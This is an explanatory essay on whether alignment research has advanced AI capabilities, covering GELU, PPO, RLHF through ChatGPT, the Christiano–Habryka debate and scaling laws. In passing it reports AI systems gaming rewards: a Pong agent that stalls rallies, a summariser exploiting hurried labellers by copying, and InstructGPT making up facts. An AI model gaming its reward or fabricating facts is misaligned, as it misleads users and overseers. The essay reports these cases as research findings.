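# Has alignment research advanced AI capabilities? The known cases, and what a lack of cases would show

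## What counts as a capabilities insight from alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when those systems are very capable. Capabilities research is work on making systems able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost, whatever their use. Some alignment researchers worry that their own results also make AI more powerful. In this debate, a capabilities insight is an idea or finding that, when used, makes AI systems more capable or makes the same capabilities cheaper.

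Most of the disputed cases concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which is called pre-training. In post-training, the developer trains it further on feedback, such as people's ratings of its answers or automatic checks of its solutions, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Much alignment research concerns post-training, which also turns the text predictor into a product. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide that encourages researchers to pursue both aims at once, lists launching products as one of the attractions of alignment work.

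If making powerful AI safe takes longer than making it powerful, then anything that brings powerful systems closer leaves less time for safety work. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, made a stark version of this argument. Her premises are that an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability that does what people want) is much harder to build than any other kind, and that far more people, with far more resources, are working on the easier task. An idea equally useful to both groups would then help the larger one more. Leake concluded that basically all ideas about AI are potentially harmful to spread, though sceptics in that year's debate over publishing asked for examples.

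Much of the field settled on a milder aim. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes it in his 2026 essay *What just happened?* as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities". This aim allows a researcher to advance capabilities somewhat, provided that alignment advances more. Ngo thinks it began as a background consideration and became important only when effective altruists, who tend to justify work by its expected consequences, gained influence in the field.

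Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tried to make the aim measurable. A researcher can improve a model's score on a safety measure, such as how well it flags unfamiliar inputs, either without making the model better in general or by building one that is better at everything. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general gain in the second case a capabilities externality. They regard its effect on overall safety as unclear, because a more intelligent model avoids more mistakes but can also do more damage. They advise safety researchers to report both the change in the safety measure and the change in a measure that tracks general ability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet.

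They also answer colleagues who say that safety research needs more capable systems to study. They reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such systems, and that the rest of the field will develop them anyway. If capabilities research is as crowded as they say, safety researchers have little reason to join it, but an incidental capabilities contribution from a safety researcher also makes less difference.

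### Four tests for an example

When someone offers a finding as a case of alignment research advancing capabilities, there are four things to check:

- Motive: did the researchers do the work in order to reduce risks from misaligned AI?
- Priority: was the idea new when they published it?
- Uptake: did people who build stronger systems use it?
- Time gained: how much later would the advance have come without them?

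A finding can meet three of these criteria and fail the fourth. For example, a general tool that a researcher invented simply because it works better fails on motive. Even if the tool is new, every major developer adopts it, and nobody else was close to inventing it, it isn't evidence of how alignment research affects capabilities. Motive is also hard to establish. Researchers choose which purpose to state in a paper, they often have several reasons at once, and those at AI companies have some incentive to describe useful engineering as safety work.

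A safety team's work does not meet the priority criterion if it only popularized an existing technique. The team then deserves less credit for the idea, but its paper may still have sped up progress by leading developers to adopt the technique sooner.

Uptake fails when developers do not use a good idea. An alignment researcher might publish something that nobody else would have found for ten years, but developers might never read it, or might find that it stops helping on large models. Failing to find uptake is weaker evidence that there was none than it looks, because companies do not disclose everything that goes into their systems.

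An insight does not meet the time-gained criterion if a rival was about to publish the same thing. This is the hardest of the four criteria to judge because it depends on what would have happened without the alignment research. The best evidence is indirect: near-simultaneous discoveries, close substitutes already in print, or a visible commercial reason for others to pursue the same idea. Time gained also matters most for assessing harm. If every laboratory uses an alignment-motivated idea that would have turned up elsewhere within two months, the idea advanced capabilities by two months at most.

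### GELU and PPO

Motive needs to be considered separately. For example, people with a record of concern about AI safety helped create two widely used tools that had no stated safety purpose.

The Gaussian Error Linear Unit, or GELU, is an activation function. Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve, without which the whole stack of layers would reduce to one linear formula. A common choice in 2016 was the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smoother curve:

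GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. An input of 1 becomes about 0.84 and an input of −1 becomes about −0.16, where the ReLU would give 1 and 0. The formula comes from dropout, a technique that switches units off at random during training. Hendrycks and Gimpel set the probability that a unit stays on to Φ(x), which rises with its input x, so its average output is x · Φ(x).

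"Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)" presents the GELU as a "high-performing neural network activation function" and reports lower error than the ReLU and the ELU, two rival functions, on every task tried.

| Task (median test error) | GELU | ReLU | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech in tweets | 12.57% | 12.67% | 12.91% |
| Recognising speech sounds (TIMIT) | 29.3% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
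| Classifying images, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 7.89% | 8.16% | 8.41% |
| Classifying images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.74% | 21.77% | 22.98% |

The GELU paper does not mention safety or alignment. Its closest result is an experiment with noisy images of handwritten digits, in which the GELU network performed as well as the others or better, and the paper presents this as further evidence of GELU's quality. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, urged safety researchers six years later, with Mazeika, to avoid capabilities externalities. The paper cannot show what he privately hoped for in 2016, but judged by its stated purpose, GELU fails the test of motive.

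The GELU does better on priority and uptake. Its formula was new, although a 2013 method called Adaptive Dropout came close, and *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), a paper on game-playing agents, lists the language models BERT and GPT as its most notable applications. The time gained was probably small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a close relative, x · σ(x), which replaces the bell-curve probability with the more familiar logistic curve. It did worse than the GELU but usually better than the ReLU and the ELU, so a usable substitute was close at hand. The GELU's margins in the table are also modest, though small networks from 2016 are a poor guide to its value in a large language model.

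Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program follows a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Taking many training steps on the same batch of experience saves data but can wreck the policy. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), prevented this by limiting how far the policy could move, at the price of some complicated mathematics. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found a simpler brake. They take the ratio r between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximise the average of

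min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A measures how much better than expected the action turned out, and "clip" holds r within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 10% earns no further credit once its probability passes 12%, so training has no reason to push it further on that batch.

On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version of PPO averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping or any other restraint on its updates averaged −0.39. PPO learned fastest in 30 of 49 Atari games, but ACER, a more complicated method, performed best at the end of training in 28.

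Schulman and colleagues say they wanted a method that was scalable, data-efficient and robust. Here "robust", which is also a safety term, means that the method succeeds on a variety of problems without fresh tuning. Nothing in their stated aim concerns AI risk. Yet a year earlier Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a founding text of practical safety research. *Concrete Problems* set out five research problems connected with accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, including agents that game their reward and agents that cause damage on the way to a goal. It gave the growing promise of reinforcement learning as one reason such problems were becoming more pressing. Ngo describes Schulman as sympathetic enough to safety to co-write that paper, but as working mainly on reinforcement learning.

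So PPO fails on motive as well. It was also only partly new. The quantity it clips comes from 2002 work by Kakade and Langford, and TRPO already limited the size of each update, but the clipping was new. Others adopted PPO quickly. Heess and colleagues were using a variant to teach simulated robots to walk at about the time the paper appeared, and OpenAI later used PPO to train language models on human feedback. It is harder to say how much time the algorithm saved. A variant that penalised large changes instead of clipping them scored 0.74 on the robot tasks, which suggests that developers would have had a tolerable method without clipping. But PPO required changing only a few lines of a standard program, and ease of use can decide whether people adopt a method at all.

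These two tools therefore don't count as products of alignment research, but they plainly count as contributions to capabilities by people who cared about safety. Ngo's thesis, that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing the frontier, is primarily about people. Switching between these two ways of counting without saying so can make the list of examples look much longer or much shorter than it is.

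### Whether the line can be drawn at all

All of this assumes that alignment and capabilities are different things, which people often dispute. If alignment means getting a system to do what its user intends, then making a chess program win more often makes it both more capable and better aligned, since its user intends it to win. Hendrycks and Mazeika largely concede this about training a model on people's preferences about everyday tasks, which they say can amount to making it generally more intelligent because people prefer smarter models. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues welcomed the connection. They expected that solving their safety problems would help the field build more useful systems, and noted that one of their proposals, teaching an agent about side effects separately from its main task, might also help it learn new tasks faster.

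In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the objection statistically. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most. That dimension accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by this score matched their ranking on tests that people use to measure alignment. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions judged by a language model, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers. Ordinary capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the two alignment tests tracked general capability about as closely as the capabilities tests tracked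 each other.

That is strong evidence against using those two tests to demonstrate progress in alignment, but weaker evidence about alignment research itself. The correlation shows that more capable models please people more, which one would expect if capability drives the scores. It doesn't show whether work aimed at alignment makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues still distinguish safety from capability, and propose defining safety research as a set of goals that researchers can separate from general capability by measurement.

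The usual reply to the objection is that a rough line still separates most work. Faster chips, better programming libraries and better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a network during training) make AI more powerful without affecting what a system tries to do. Training an agent to avoid acquiring power, by contrast, would tend to make it less effective because it would have fewer options. A highly competent system could also be profitable without caring about the people it works for, as long as they kept it under control. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar point using an old distinction from ethics, noting that a person can be knowledgeable, quick and rigorous without being honest or kind.

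A single topic can also include both capabilities and safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy (being right), calibration (being as confident as one's record warrants) and honesty. Accuracy is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

Ngo objects for a different, historical reason. He writes that the distinction "lost most of its meaning" because, in his account, people at the leading companies justified capabilities work in the language of alignment, and the alignment community let them. The distinction may still be usable for sorting past work if we ignore the label and look at what the researchers set out to do and what others then did with the result. Sorted that way, the same work can be both alignment research and a capabilities insight. The definition in the chess example would make the sorting useless, because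 it counts any gain in usefulness as a gain in alignment, and so every larger model as an alignment result.

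## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The researchers who developed it for language models said they were doing alignment research, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. It therefore passes the tests of motive and uptake more easily than the GELU or PPO. People still disagree about how much of it was new and how long other developers would have taken to reach the same result.

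Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. One is easy to write for chess, where the rules determine who won, but nobody knows how to write one for most of the things people want from a computer, such as good summaries. Readers can still say which of two summaries they prefer, and RLHF turns those choices into a reward.

### How the method works

A developer usually begins with a language model already trained to imitate good answers written by people (supervised fine-tuning). The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best. The developer collects thousands of these choices.

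Next comes the reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer. Its training rests on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

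Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, and Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 0.73. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chose A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the person chose B. In the second case, training corrects the two scores nearly three times as strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing, and developers fix the zero point by convention.

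In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't have to read these answers, which makes the method affordable. In one early project, 60,000 human judgements were enough to train a model on two million scored answers.

A reward model is only reliable on text that resembles what it learned from, and a language model under pressure to score well will drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

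R = r(answer) − β · log( p_new(answer) / p_old(answer) )

Here p_old is the probability that the starting model gives to the answer, p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.97.

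This trade-off has an exact solution, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used to check how close their training came to the optimum:

p_best(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) · e^( r(answer) / β )

The ideal result is a reweighting of the answers the starting model could already give. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 0.2, then with β at 0.1 the higher-scoring one becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other. An answer that had zero probability at the start stays at zero. People who play down RLHF's effect on capabilities can cite this, since in theory the method only brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training. The distinction matters less in practice, because a model that gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts is of little use until that answer becomes the usual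 one.

### From simulated robots to summaries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, began the line of work that led to ChatGPT. People watched pairs of video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip they preferred. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent trained on the reward model's output without seeing the task's real score. With 700 human choices per task, agents came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 choices each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat the one that saw the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, but in Qbert the human-trained agent never got past the first level.

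In the most striking demonstration, the researchers used 900 human choices, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. This task had no true score, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for it by hand. Human labour was also no longer a serious obstacle. At the American minimum wage, the labels for an Atari game cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing.

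Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for the work. The first was that a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that maximises the reward without doing what the person wanted, a problem they tied to recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. The second was that reinforcement learning could have a much larger impact if it no longer needed a well-specified reward. They also documented a failure relevant to safety research. When they collected all the feedback at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to rallies that went on indefinitely.

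The basic idea was not new in 2017. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of work on learning from human ratings and rankings, and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag from 2012 and 2014. They took their way of asking for feedback largely from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and co-authors. These earlier systems were small. Akrour's handled continuous problems with four degrees of freedom and relied on hand-chosen features, whereas the 2017 agents learned from scratch in tasks with dozens of degrees of freedom. At this stage, then, the alignment researchers contributed scale and evidence that the method needed little enough human feedback to be practical.

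Ziegler, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models. They called reward learning for language "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In their first experiment, labellers read the opening of a passage from a novel and picked the best of four continuations. After 5,000 such choices, the labellers preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time when judging cheerfulness and 86% of the time when judging vivid description.

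Summaries went less well. After the model was trained on 60,000 human choices, labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but it was mostly copying whole sentences out of the posts. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and labellers in a hurry could check for copying quickly. They liked it so much that they narrowly preferred the first three sentences of a post to the trained model's summary. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had evaluated something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

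By then other researchers were also using human judgements as a reward in language tasks. Florian Böhm and co-authors learned a reward for summaries from human ratings and optimised it with reinforcement learning, in work that Ziegler and colleagues describe as concurrent with their own. Two groups had already tried human feedback, one in translation and one in dialogue, and the dialogue group, led by Natasha Jaques, had used the drift penalty. Ziegler and colleagues claimed that their own work covered a broader range of tasks and used more compute.

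A year later, much of the same team fixed the labelling in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their rate of agreement with the researchers, which was 77%. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their methods, since more powerful systems' mistakes would be harder to spot than a made-up fact in a summary.

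"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" compares RLHF directly with supervised training. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries of Reddit posts to the users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times the size, the figure was 43%. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which accounts for about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. With length held constant, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The RLHF models also summarised news articles well, although their human feedback had covered only Reddit posts.

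### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summarising to the wide range of requests that a product's customers make. It applied the method to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, and called the result InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI used these for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these rankings, then used PPO to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

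The resulting comparisons are the best published evidence on what each stage of training adds.

| 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT against | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 of the same size | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised training on the contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
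| GPT-3 after training on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The most quoted finding is that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that the small model was trained on these same labellers' preferences and had probably overfitted to them. Ngo reports her objection in a footnote to *What just happened?* and finds it plausible, but doesn't think it changes much.

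Ouyang and colleagues had checked for a narrow form of this problem, and found that the model had not merely learned the quirks of the some 40 people who labelled its training data. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of that data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the held-out labellers, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on.

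A broader form of the objection survives, because people can prefer a model's answers without the model knowing more. The second group of labellers also came from the same labour suppliers as the first. On TruthfulQA, which tests models with questions that invite common misconceptions, the small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. RLHF also lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss, though not all of it, by mixing some ordinary pre-training back in. The comparison shows that a small model that follows instructions can be more useful to customers than a huge one that does not.

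That is still a capabilities insight, since it lets developers reach a given level of usefulness with much less computing. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues themselves wrote that, for their customers' tasks, investing in the alignment of existing models was at that point "more cost-effective than training larger models".

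Their alignment argument for this was that developers may not adopt a method that makes a model safer but less useful, so alignment researchers should look for methods with a low alignment tax. The argument is reasonable, but following it also favors methods with commercial appeal. A company with no interest in alignment would still want a technique that fully met this standard.

Ouyang and colleagues present the work as part of a programme for aligning future systems, and describe RLHF as a building block in several proposals for supervising AI that surpasses humans. Ngo is sceptical, and argues in *What just happened?* that little in these papers differs from what a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done. He also points out that Christiano's theoretical case for safety relied heavily on the properties of models that imitate people, yet the papers added reinforcement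 learning because it performed better. Both observations are fair, but neither shows that the stated motive was false, since researchers can sincerely want a building block for later safety work and still pick the version that performs best. RLHF meets the test of motive, judged by what its developers said at each stage from 2017 to 2022.

### WebGPT, ChatGPT and Sparrow

ChatGPT's direct predecessor was a different OpenAI project, WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet while it answered questions. John Schulman, who had led the work on PPO, was working on WebGPT by 2021. Ngo remembers him giving an alignment rationale for it, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. This rationale attracted several researchers who cared mainly about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. Ouyang and colleagues also cite WebGPT as a way of making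 models more truthful.

According to *What just happened?*, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. Someone on the team at the time described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", meaning that OpenAI kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training but dropped the browsing because it was unreliable. This is one insider's recollection of what colleagues said, but it fits the overlap in staff, since Schulman and Hilton co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and Wu was one of its lead authors.

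In 2022, DeepMind had its own RLHF chatbot, Sparrow. Geoffrey Irving led its development, and DeepMind presented it as a way to improve the alignment of dialogue agents. Ngo considers it important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. He also quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who recalled expecting the project to fail because just using reinforcement learning seemed too easy. When it worked, Hassabis concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

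Hassabis had no reason to flatter the alignment community, and he is describing a need he had failed to foresee. His remark suggests that the head of a leading laboratory famous for reinforcement learning would not have pursued RLHF for chatbots without people like Irving to push it. It is weaker evidence that RLHF was necessary, because he compares the tuned model with "raw networks", and supervised training on good conversations would also have improved on those. Sparrow was not an independent discovery, since Irving had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2019 paper with Ziegler.

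### The dispute over ChatGPT's success

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Within weeks, the alignment community was arguing over its share of the responsibility. Christiano, who had led the human-feedback team at OpenAI before leaving to found the Alignment Research Center, published a defence of the team's work in early 2023. Oliver Habryka, a prominent organiser in the AI safety community, challenged him at length.

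Christiano argued that RLHF had mattered little commercially up to that point. He thought that training only by imitation on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT caused a sensation mainly because the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3 and the public didn't know what language models could do by then. People would soon have found out another way, perhaps through the release of GPT-4. He also thought that someone would have developed RLHF anyway. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good.

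Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT led to on the order of $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also complained that people had justified their work on RLHF by saying it might well not happen without them, but now excused its side effects by saying it would have happened anyway. Christiano answered a similar charge by saying that most work in science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner or in a different way. That answer resolves the contradiction, but it implies that RLHF researchers sped something up, and the question becomes how much.

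**Whether imitation would have done nearly as well.** The published comparisons count against Christiano here, though less than his critics suggest. Ngo cites the finding about the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT but mistakenly says it beat a model with supervised fine-tuning, when it beat plain GPT-3. The relevant comparison is with a supervised model of equal size, to which labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT 73% of the time. In Bradley–Terry terms this is a score difference of about 1.0, as in the worked example above. The 85% preference over plain GPT-3 corresponds to a difference of about 1.7. If such differences add up, RLHF supplied somewhat more than half of the total improvement and supervised training the rest. This estimate is rough, since labellers preferred InstructGPT at a nearly equal rate, 71%, over a GPT-3 that had only a well-chosen prompt, but RLHF's share was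 clearly large.

The comparison by Stiennon and colleagues shows an even bigger advantage for RLHF, but it is a less fair test of Christiano's claim, which was about good examples. Their supervised models learned to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and many of those summaries were mediocre. Some evidence suggests that better examples help a lot. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers used just 100 pieces of written human feedback to obtain improved summaries, selected the best, and trained a model to imitate them. People preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT's. However, InstructGPT was a general-purpose model, while the other had just been trained for this task, so the result shows that imitation can work well, but not that it would have been enough for a chatbot.

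Christiano's own evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which he thought differed only modestly in quality. OpenAI had tuned the first with supervised learning and the second with reinforcement learning, using PPO and a reward model. But the first seems to have learned from outputs that human reviewers had rated highly. If so, both models depended on human feedback, and comparing them can show what reinforcement learning added but not how a chatbot would have turned out without any ratings. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models.

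Habryka's claim that RLHF was the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 is too strong. The two also differed in their underlying model and supervised training, and ChatGPT came with a free, simple chat window. Even within InstructGPT, where the underlying model stayed the same, the supervised stage produced a good part of the gain. The training method also can't explain the whole reaction to ChatGPT, because OpenAI had offered customers models of the InstructGPT type well before then without causing comparable excitement.

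Habryka's better argument was about control. A company that releases a chatbot worries more about its worst answers than its average one, and he thought RLHF was much better than imitation at preventing the worst ones. Ouyang and colleagues' results partly support this. On tasks where it should have used only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of its answers, against 41% for GPT-3. Their results on offensive language are evidence against it. The supervised model was the least toxic of the models tested, although labellers also liked its answers least, possibly because many were very short. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3 did. These models were trained to put helpfulness to the user first, so the results don't show how well RLHF can prevent harmful answers when a developer uses it for that purpose. But the claim about control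 lacked clear published support in early 2022.

The record before 2020 supports Christiano's view that someone else would have developed the method. Akrour, Wilson, Böhm and Jaques had each published parts of it, and the reward model's loss is a standard tool for learning rankings. Other groups were also developing substitutes. FLAN and T0 trained models to follow instructions without human ratings, but they improved GPT-3 only about as much as a well-chosen prompt did. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this weakness to the choice of tasks. Classification and question answering with easily checked answers made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up 57%. Another commercial developer with customers would have had good reason to notice this mismatch.

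Events from 2020 to 2022 support Habryka's view. He pointed out that, by the time of ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up an RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. He overlooked Sparrow, but Irving's role there supports his point. Schulman is a poor example of an outsider who would have arrived at RLHF independently, since he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and worked alongside the people developing RLHF. Habryka thought that Schulman would have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Ngo argues more generally that most of the people who might otherwise have built a ChatGPT were also researchers with alignment motives, each of whom reasoned that someone else would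 do it.

Because the ingredients of RLHF were widely available, it or a decent substitute would very likely have arrived without alignment researchers. But nearly everyone who combined those ingredients at scale belonged to one small network, so there is much less reason to think it would have arrived by 2022.

**How much ChatGPT changed.** Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure outlandish, partly because he took it to refer to OpenAI. Habryka explained that he meant all investment in AI, which he guessed was between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023. That would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said that he would probably agree. They still disagreed about how long withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AI with general human-level abilities. Christiano guessed 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go disproportionately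 into the most ambitious research and because ChatGPT had set Google and Microsoft racing against each other.

Both estimates are about ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which on his numbers would make RLHF's own contribution at least four to eight weeks. The published experiments measure which answers people prefer, not what investors do, so they cannot test these guesses. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how history works as much as about RLHF. Christiano said he tends to think fundamentals decide the course of a technology, and that Habryka tends to see it as more contingent.

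Christiano did accept one argument against his own work, that alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, without much loss to safety. He had developed RLHF partly as a step towards more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He had expected those methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but his estimate of the size needed was about 100 times too low. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 either. Separately, he argued that using up easy improvements early avoids a sudden jump later. He thought the larger harm, if any, came from safety-minded people helping to train language models in the first place.

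### RLHF since ChatGPT

Developers soon found ways to simplify the method. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists three alternatives that had appeared by early 2024. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. It follows from the exact solution given earlier, in which the best model's probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by e^(r/β). The reward must then equal β · log( p_new / p_old ) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so a developer can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the human choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

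Another alternative, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs no comparisons, only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. These methods show that PPO and a separate reward model were not necessary. They are weaker evidence of what would have happened without RLHF, at least for DPO, because its derivation starts from RLHF's objective.

By 2025 and 2026, training feedback came from several sources, including human preferences, automatic checks of solutions, and judgements by other AI models. In August 2026, Ngo described Anthropic as having handed more and more of the judging to AI. The leading companies do not publish their full training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a current model's ability still depends on people comparing answers.

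## Scaling laws and the growth of language models

RLHF needs a language model that already writes well, and OpenAI got one mainly by making its models larger. The original GPT had 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in 2018, GPT-2 had up to 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. People who had already expressed concern about AI risk drove much of this growth, and some of them gave safety as a reason. If their work counts as alignment research, it probably advanced capabilities more than any other alignment research, including RLHF.

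### What a scaling law says

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much a language model improves as it grows. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. With enough data and training, the loss depends on the number of parameters, N, in a simple way:

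L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is about 8.8 × 10^13

Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, which is a reduction of about 5%. This kind of relationship is called a power law. The gains are predictable but small, since halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many.

The formula predicts a loss of about 2.3 for GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and about 1.6 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 20% would have a loss of 1.6, so the formula predicts that the typical probability of the right token doubles from GPT-2 to GPT-3. This is only a rough guide, because GPT-3 is over 100 times larger than any model in the study and was trained on a different mix of text. Researchers also can't tell from a lower loss which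 new abilities a model will have.

The training text was about 20 million web pages linked from Reddit posts that other users had voted up. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network mattered little. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model shaped like GPT-2, with 48 narrower layers. Performance on books and Wikipedia improved roughly in step with performance on the training text, so the gains weren't limited to the kinds of pages Reddit users link to. The researchers saw no sign of the trend flattening at the largest sizes, though they noted that it must eventually.

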